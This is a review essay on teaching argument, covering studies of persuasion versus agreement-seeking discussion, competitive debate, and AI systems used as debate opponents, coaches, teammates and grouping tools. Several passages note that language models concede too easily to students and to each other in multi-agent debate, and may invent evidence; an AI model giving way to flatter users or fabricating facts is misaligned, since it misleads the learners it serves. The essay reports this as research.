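Kuhn's students tried to convince their opponents, while the Johnsons' students had to agree on a conclusion. This difference may affect what students learn, because people who want to win can only dismiss a good objection or move to a stronger point, while people who are trying to decide can also adjust or abandon their position.

Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009), in *Deliberation versus Dispute*, studied about 100 Spanish students, mostly aged 12, during eight science lessons on energy and climate change. On three occasions, students in two groups talked with a classmate who disagreed with them about a question such as whether to build wind farms. One group was told to persuade their partners, and the other to reach agreement with them. Students in a third group worked alone, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

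Before and after the lessons, students took a knowledge test and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Task | Knowledge, before and after | Quality of argument, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the partner | 1.5, 5.3 | 0.1, 2.9 |
| Reach agreement | 1.7, 6.7 | 0.6, 4.5 |
| Work alone | 1.0, 3.7 | 0.2, 1.9 |

Students who sought agreement wrote significantly better arguments than either of the other groups. They also scored higher on the knowledge test than students who worked alone, but their lead over the persuaders was not significant. Neither the persuaders' arguments nor their knowledge scores were significantly better than those of students who worked alone.

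The essay question asked for the advantages and disadvantages of each energy source. Even so, only 12 of the 31 students who had tried to persuade discussed the limits of their own proposal, compared with 22 of the 34 who had sought agreement. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two discussion groups and had the rest work alone, so the comparison between the two discussion groups is more reliable than comparisons with the students who worked alone.

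Recordings of the conversations help explain the result. Persuaders made more than twice as many bare assertions, such as "I'm right" or "No way", as students seeking agreement. In one conversation, two boys repeatedly told each other that nuclear power was better or worse, and one boy's reason was that he said so. In a conversation aimed at agreement, one student favoured fossil fuels and the other nuclear power. They accepted that both sources had serious drawbacks and considered wind farms instead. When one objected that building them would destroy woodland, the other suggested windy places without trees.

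*The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, by Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues, compared 31 pairs who tried to persuade each other with 34 who sought agreement. The pairs who sought agreement still offered criticism, and they scored higher on five of the six kinds of argument that included a rebuttal. The group sizes match those of the 2009 experiment, so the two papers may describe the same conversations. Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (2015) later found that students who argued to reach a conclusion also made more use of their partners' ideas.

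In what researchers such as Christa Asterhan and Baruch Schwarz call deliberative argumentation, students criticise ideas without attacking each other and try to understand the question together. This is difficult to bring about because a discussion can easily become a contest or end in quick agreement. Kleiman and colleagues call it consensual argumentation when students settle on an answer without examining the alternatives. AI models that debate one another often settle on answers in this way too.

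Instructions to seek agreement may therefore help only if students still feel free to object. They may also suit some ages better than others. *Persuasion versus deliberation*, a study of 168 Chinese fourth-graders, found that each goal had distinct advantages. In related research, elementary school students who had deliberated were more likely to dismiss an opposing argument than to refute it. Felton and Crowell (2022) also point out in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise* that most of the evidence comes from beginners, whom they compare with more experienced arguers.

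Kuhn's results are compatible with those of Felton and colleagues. Kuhn's students argued to win and still improved, but they worked with a partner and regularly practised reviewing their own arguments over several years, while the Spanish students had only three short conversations. None of these studies compared the two goals within a programme as long as Kuhn's. For a single topic, the Johnsons' procedure seems a sensible compromise, since students first make the strongest case for each side and then have to decide.

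### Competitive debate

Students in debate leagues argue to win, usually outside normal lessons. In the Boston league's form of debate, teams argue about what the government should do on a current issue. Education Next's *Resolved* describes fast, timed tournaments, often held on college campuses and judged by current or former college debaters.

The main difficulty in measuring the effects of debate is self-selection. Students who spend their weekends at tournaments may be more ambitious or better readers than their classmates, and might have done well without debate. Controlling for earlier test scores, Briana Mezuk's studies of the Chicago league found that debaters were more likely to finish high school than other students. But two students with the same scores can differ in motivation or in how much help they get at home.

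Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, dealt with this problem more effectively. They studied 3,515 students who took part in the Boston league between 2007 and 2018, and compared each student's test scores while in debate with the same student's scores at other times. This method, known as student fixed effects, removes the influence of student traits that do not change, so consistently high English scores do not inflate the estimated benefit of debate.

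Debate raised English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Schueler and Larned equate this with 68% of what students typically learn in ninth grade. Students improved mostly in analysing texts and less in routine reading skills. The gains were largest among students who had low scores before they joined the league.

The method cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happen when a student joins debate. For example, an inspiring teacher might get a student interested in politics, which could lead the student to take up debate and also improve their reading. A general increase in motivation is a less likely explanation, because it should also have raised mathematics scores and attendance. Brookings' *How competitive debate can improve public education* reports that the study found no significant effect on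 either.

Debaters were also more likely to graduate and go to college, but this evidence is weaker. A student graduates only once, so researchers cannot compare the same student's graduation with and without debate. They have to compare debaters with other students, which brings back the problem of self-selection. Even if debate increases college enrolment, the reason may have little to do with argument, since tournaments also take students to college campuses and introduce them to people who have studied there.

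Schueler and Larned recommend further research on whether students who do not choose to join a league would also benefit, and on how debate compares with other activities outside lessons. Kuhn's programme offers some evidence on the first question, because whole classes took part whether or not they liked debating. But it measured the quality of students' essays, so it cannot show whether compulsory debate would also raise reading scores.

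## Artificial opponents and partners for learners

Iordanou and Kuhn's pupils faced human opponents over many lessons, which many schools cannot arrange. According to Education Next's *Arguing for AI in the Classroom*, schools with more resources are more likely to offer debate programmes. A language model could let any student with a computer argue either side of a question at any hour.

A model, however, argues for whichever side its instructions name, so it resembles a devil's advocate more than a sincere dissenter. Because it is trained to be helpful, it tends to give way. Students also expect AI systems to help them. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people reacted worse when an AI system contradicted them than when a person did.

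AI systems can take four roles when students learn to argue. An opponent argues against the student. A teammate works with the student towards a shared result but disagrees along the way. A coach comments on the student's arguments without taking a side, and an organiser only suggests which students should argue with each other.

### Coaches that comment on arguments

Before large language models, programs could comment on a student's argument but could seldom argue convincingly themselves. ArgueTutor, which Thiemo Wambsganss and others presented in 2021, gave students feedback on their writing through a chat window. It used a program that had learned to recognise claims and the premises that support them. To train such programs, Wambsganss's group had collected 1,000 reviews that students wrote of each other's business models, and had people mark the claims and premises. Wambsganss, Guggisberg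 and Söllner (2021) also used German peer reviews to train a similar chatbot, ArgueBot.

Suppose a student writes, "Your app needs a free version. Most students won't pay for something they haven't tried." The program should label the first sentence as a claim and the second as its premise. If the student had left out the second sentence, the program could have pointed out that the claim had no support. But such a program recognises only the form of an argument, so it would not detect a false premise.

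In a trial with 55 students, those who used ArgueTutor wrote more convincing and better-argued texts than those who used a conventional writing tool. The ArgueTutor group had its feedback while writing, so the result does not show that they had learned to argue better on their own.

*Improving Students' Argumentation Skills Using Dynamic Machine-Learning–Based Modeling* (Wambsganss, Janson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on a system that highlighted claims and premises in a student's text and drew a diagram of how they were connected. In the first two, the system improved students' texts more than a form with separate boxes for each part of an argument, and more than feedback through written messages or simple charts. To test for lasting effects, the third had students practise for three months and then write about a subject outside their course. Those who had received individual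 feedback did better than those who had received only general guidance or none.

The researchers measured the arguments' formal quality, which the system coaches, and had people rate how persuasive the texts were. In their summary, they claim an improvement only in formal quality.

*Learning to give a complete argument with a conversational agent* also tested students without the chatbot. After one group had practised with it, both groups answered two further questions alone, the second on a different subject. The students who had practised wrote a larger share of argumentative sentences in both answers. The p-values, 0.042 and 0.045, come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for both, so this is weak evidence.

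Recent studies of coaches built on large language models are less informative about learning. In *AI as a debate coach* (Huang, 2026), students' confidence in their debating rose over two phases of AI-assisted preparation. They found AI most useful for refining speeches, finding evidence and developing arguments, and least useful for practising delivery. *Debate Guru* (Nadan, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in confidence, reasoning and engagement among about 50 pupils in grades 8 to 11. Confidence can rise simply because students become familiar with debating, even if they argue no better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of AI coaching, found that the educational studies it discussed were short or single-session and did not establish whether the effects lasted.

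### An opponent in a robotics course

*More Correcting or Confounding?* (Brender, Perez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between an AI opponent and a human one. Students in a graduate robotics course with 172 students argued about cases with each other in class and with a chatbot called ArguBot after class. They answered multiple-choice questions before and after arguing.

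ArguBot always argued against the student's claim, using the lecture material if the claim was wrong and defending a common misconception if it was right. A student who gives in to a misconception ends up worse off, so the researchers measured both how often students corrected wrong answers and how often they kept right ones. The same two measures show whether a debate helps a human judge.

The study used answers from 85 students who argued in class and 68 who argued with ArguBot, with some students in both groups. It found no statistically significant difference between human and AI partners on either measure. But students rated ArguBot significantly lower than a human partner and found arguing with it less interesting and enjoyable. This could limit its value as voluntary practice, even if students learn equally well from it.

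The result does not show that the two kinds of partner are equally good. If 40 students in each setting had started with a wrong answer and about half had corrected it, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Students also chose whether to take part, and those who stay after class to argue with a chatbot may be unusually motivated. Comparing the two partners with each other does not show how much either one helped.

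Part of the students' dislike may come from knowing that their opponent is a machine. *On the Trust Towards LLMs and Peers as Debate Partners*, presented in April 2026, reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of what the opponent writes. All 117 students debated with a language model about whether university cafeterias should serve only vegan meals, but the researchers told some that it was a fellow student and others that it was a language model. They measured trust and persuasion, so the experiment cannot show which label helps students learn to argue.

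Another study, IATEFL TEASIG's *AI as a critical opponent*, compares two groups in a writing course for language learners. Both receive lessons on argument, but only one also argues with ChatGPT 5.1, which challenges the students' claims and evidence. This design comes closer to comparing an AI opponent with no opponent. But if the ChatGPT group does better, the reason could be the extra practice rather than the opponent.

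A stronger trial would randomly assign students to an AI opponent, a human opponent or the same amount of solitary practice, then have them all write about a new topic without AI weeks later. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this. The review *Debate-Based Learning in Postgraduate Medical Education* cites research in which a debate bot improved students' ability to think of different ideas and analyse a problem, but this does not show that they argued better later without the bot. So far, the evidence that AI can teach argument is stronger for AI coaches than for AI opponents.

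### A teammate who disagrees

Tanprasert and colleagues studied whether an AI teammate could provide the kind of disagreement students experience in constructive controversy. They recruited 144 undergraduates online. Each chose a side on a question such as whether robots should have rights, and had about 20 minutes to prepare three arguments for that side with an AI partner. The researchers instructed the partner, a 2023 version of GPT-4, to hold the opposite view but help the student build the case.

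Every student worked with two versions of this partner, on different topics. The "unregulated" agent received its instructions only at the start. It often argued back when a student argued with it, but it might supply the next argument if a student just asked for one.

The "regulated" agent used a second copy of the model to monitor the conversation. The monitor prompted the agent to keep to its reasons for disagreeing when the two sides had not examined an issue enough, and to look for common ground when they were likely to start repeating themselves. The researchers also gave the agent an invented background and set of values on which to base its opinions.

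In one conversation, a student was preparing to argue that people are happier now than in the past. The regulated agent suggested that society had become better at dealing with mental health problems. When the student asked for examples, the agent instead questioned the argument, saying that stress and anxiety were rising. The student asked for a different argument, and the agent agreed. Even with a monitor, students could sometimes avoid an objection by changing the subject.

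After each session, students marked messages that seemed too cooperative or too contradictory. They more often marked the unregulated agent's messages as too cooperative and the regulated agent's as too contradictory. One student complained that having to run every idea past the agent was extra work, and another said that the agent got sidetracked into criticising arguments.

The researchers divided the students into two types. The 77 "efficiency-driven" students wanted control and help with the task, and felt more in control with the unregulated agent. The 67 "curiosity-driven" students wanted a challenge, and 56 of them preferred the regulated agent. The researchers used students' comments about the agents to develop the two types, which makes these preferences less surprising. A questionnaire given beforehand might not sort students as well.

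Conversations with the regulated agent had more turns, but the resulting arguments were no better, and those from efficiency-driven students were less varied. The researchers and GPT-4 graded the arguments for logical strength and variety, so they could have missed other benefits, such as a better understanding of the opposing side.

Half the students also read a description of how each agent was designed to behave. According to the paper's summary, this lowered students' opinion of the agents' abilities, but the detailed results are mixed. Curiosity-driven students who read the description thought both agents were worse at exploring different perspectives, while efficiency-driven students who read it thought the regulated agent was more rational. These efficiency-driven students also wrote weaker arguments, mainly because they did less to answer objections. The researchers suggest that these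 students may have accepted the agent's disagreement as part of its design and felt less need to respond to it.

The experiment shows how students react to disagreement from an AI teammate, but not whether they learn from it, because it had no comparison group that prepared arguments alone and no later test without the agent. It was also the students' first session with such agents, and they might make better use of the objections with practice.

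### Choosing which students should argue

ArguAgent, a system developed by Kleiman and colleagues, groups students to argue with each other instead of arguing with them itself. Students first write their own answer to a question, and the system suggests groups whose members disagree but argue about equally well. Earlier research suggests that students of similar ability participate more equally in discussions and are better at keeping each other's thinking on track.

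The system scores each answer from 0 to 4. In the test question, students had to say whether all objects change shape when they collide.

| Score | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relevant claim | Names a favourite video |
| 1 | A claim | Objects change shape only if they break |
| 2 | A claim and evidence | All objects do, because the tennis ball went flat |
| 3 | Reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | The collision force changed the balloon, so it must also change the bowling ball, perhaps too little to see |
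| 4 | All of this and a response to another view | All objects deform slightly, but only soft ones change visibly |

A language model then sorts the answers by position, and an ordinary program forms groups of three. A possible group gets 40 points if its members hold different positions and loses 20 if they all agree. It also gets 30 points if their scores differ by one level or 10 if the scores are equal, but loses 100 if they differ by more. A group with different positions therefore gets 70 points if its members' scores are one level apart and −60 if they are two levels apart. A group whose members all agree and have scores one level apart gets 10.

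The researchers wrote 200 answers imitating those of middle-school students and compared the system's scores with human ones. With basic instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers 0.85 levels too high on average, often because it treated a longer version of a claim as reasoning. Its scores matched the human ones 42.4% of the time. More precise instructions raised this to 50.3%, and using GPT-5.2 with the same instructions raised it to 68.7%.

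Kleiman and colleagues credit the instructions with 89% of the improvement and conclude that schools can use the cheaper model. Their calculation uses a measure that gives more weight to large errors. When improvement is measured by exact matches, about 70% of it came from the newer model. The best choice of model depends on how much small scoring errors harm the groups.

To test the grouping, the researchers simulated 100 classes of 24 students. In these classes, 95.4% of the groups contained different positions and had scores within one level, compared with 30.3% when students were grouped at random. But the simulation assumed that every student's score and position were known. If errors are independent, GPT-5.2 would score all three members of a group correctly only about a third of the time (0.687³ = 0.32). Many of these errors would still leave an acceptable group, but some would not.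 The system also misidentified the position in 26% of the answers where the writer said all objects change shape, often because the writer had hedged.

The simulation also spread students randomly over four positions, whereas a real class may mostly agree. If 20 of 24 students hold the same view, at most four of the eight groups can contain any disagreement. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the system had not been used with real classes, though a classroom pilot was planned for that spring. Until researchers compare the system's groups with random ones in real lessons, it remains unclear whether students argue better in the system's groups.

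### Evidence cards by students and by GPT

In American college policy debate, students prepare "evidence cards" before a tournament. They take a passage from an article or report, underline the main points, highlight the words they will read aloud, and add a tag, which is a short summary of the argument. Choosing the right words takes judgement, which students usually need a coach to learn.

Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, gave GPT the source texts of 30 student debate cards on one topic and had it write its own versions. They rated both sets for credibility, emotional appeal and logical reasoning. The sets did not differ significantly in credibility or emotional appeal, but the students' cards were clearly better in logical reasoning. Cause-and-effect reasoning appeared in 97% of the students' cards and 37% of GPT's, while 47%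 of GPT's cards relied on widely accepted facts, compared with 20% of the students'.

The equal credibility is unsurprising, because both sets used the same sources. GPT's passages for reading aloud averaged 24 words, compared with 67 in the other set, which left less room to explain how one thing causes another. The paper names the model as GPT-4-turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another. Both date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers gave the model no examples of good cards, so newer models or better instructions might close the gap. The study rated the written cards but did not test which would win debates.

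For teaching, who does the thinking matters more than who writes the better card. A student who reads aloud a card that GPT prepared may argue more persuasively without having practised selecting evidence.

### Easy agreement, borrowed arguments and false evidence

An AI partner that concedes too easily deprives students of the objections they are supposed to answer. Models also tend to concede to each other in multi-agent debate. Designers can respond by keeping the AI on the opposing side, as in ArguBot, or by monitoring the conversation, as Tanprasert and colleagues did. In their study, monitoring produced more disagreement but not better arguments.

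An opponent that never concedes would also be a poor example, since students need to see how a good argument changes somebody's mind. In a pilot with 24 people, the regulated agent looked for common ground more often when the student's arguments were better. This is sensible if the monitoring model can distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

How a chatbot disagrees may also matter. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes earlier research in which a chatbot that tried to persuade people made them reflect more deeply on their own views, while one that argued only to win led them to strengthen their counterarguments. A teacher might want either effect, depending on the lesson. The paper adds that little is known about how arguing with chatbots affects people's later discussions with each other.

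When a language model supplies the arguments, students may finish the task without practising how to argue. The risk is greater when the model is a teammate, because no one can tell from the finished work who contributed what. *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a study of teams that used a language model in classroom debates, warns that too much irrelevant or inaccurate material can overwhelm students and make them less critical of it.

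One remedy is to have students write before they see any AI arguments, as ArguAgent does. Another is to give them an AI-written argument and have them write the reply. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), students did this, and their counterarguments were found to contain logical reasoning. This shows that the students did some of the thinking themselves, but not that the exercise improved their reasoning.

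The same study had AI models grade the counterarguments and reports that their grades generally agreed with human ones. However, the agreement was 0.33 for all but one model, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Such grades are probably not reliable enough for teachers to decide whether students have improved.

False evidence is harder for students to deal with, because they have little way to tell from a fluent argument which facts are invented. Even adults in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The simplest protection is to limit the model to material that the teacher has checked. ArguBot looks up lecture material when it corrects a student, and Wu and colleagues gave GPT the full source text for each card. Neither study tested whether this leads students to accept fewer false claims.

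ArguBot also makes false claims by design when it defends misconceptions. Brender and colleagues found no significant difference in how often students kept right answers when they argued with ArguBot rather than with human partners. This is mildly reassuring, but a teacher who uses such an opponent should still go over the correct answers afterwards, since some students may leave the argument believing the misconception.

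A program could check every quotation in an evidence card against its source, as one did in Khan and colleagues' debates between models. Students would still have to read the source to notice a genuine quotation taken out of context. Looking for such quotations in an AI opponent's cards could be a useful exercise.
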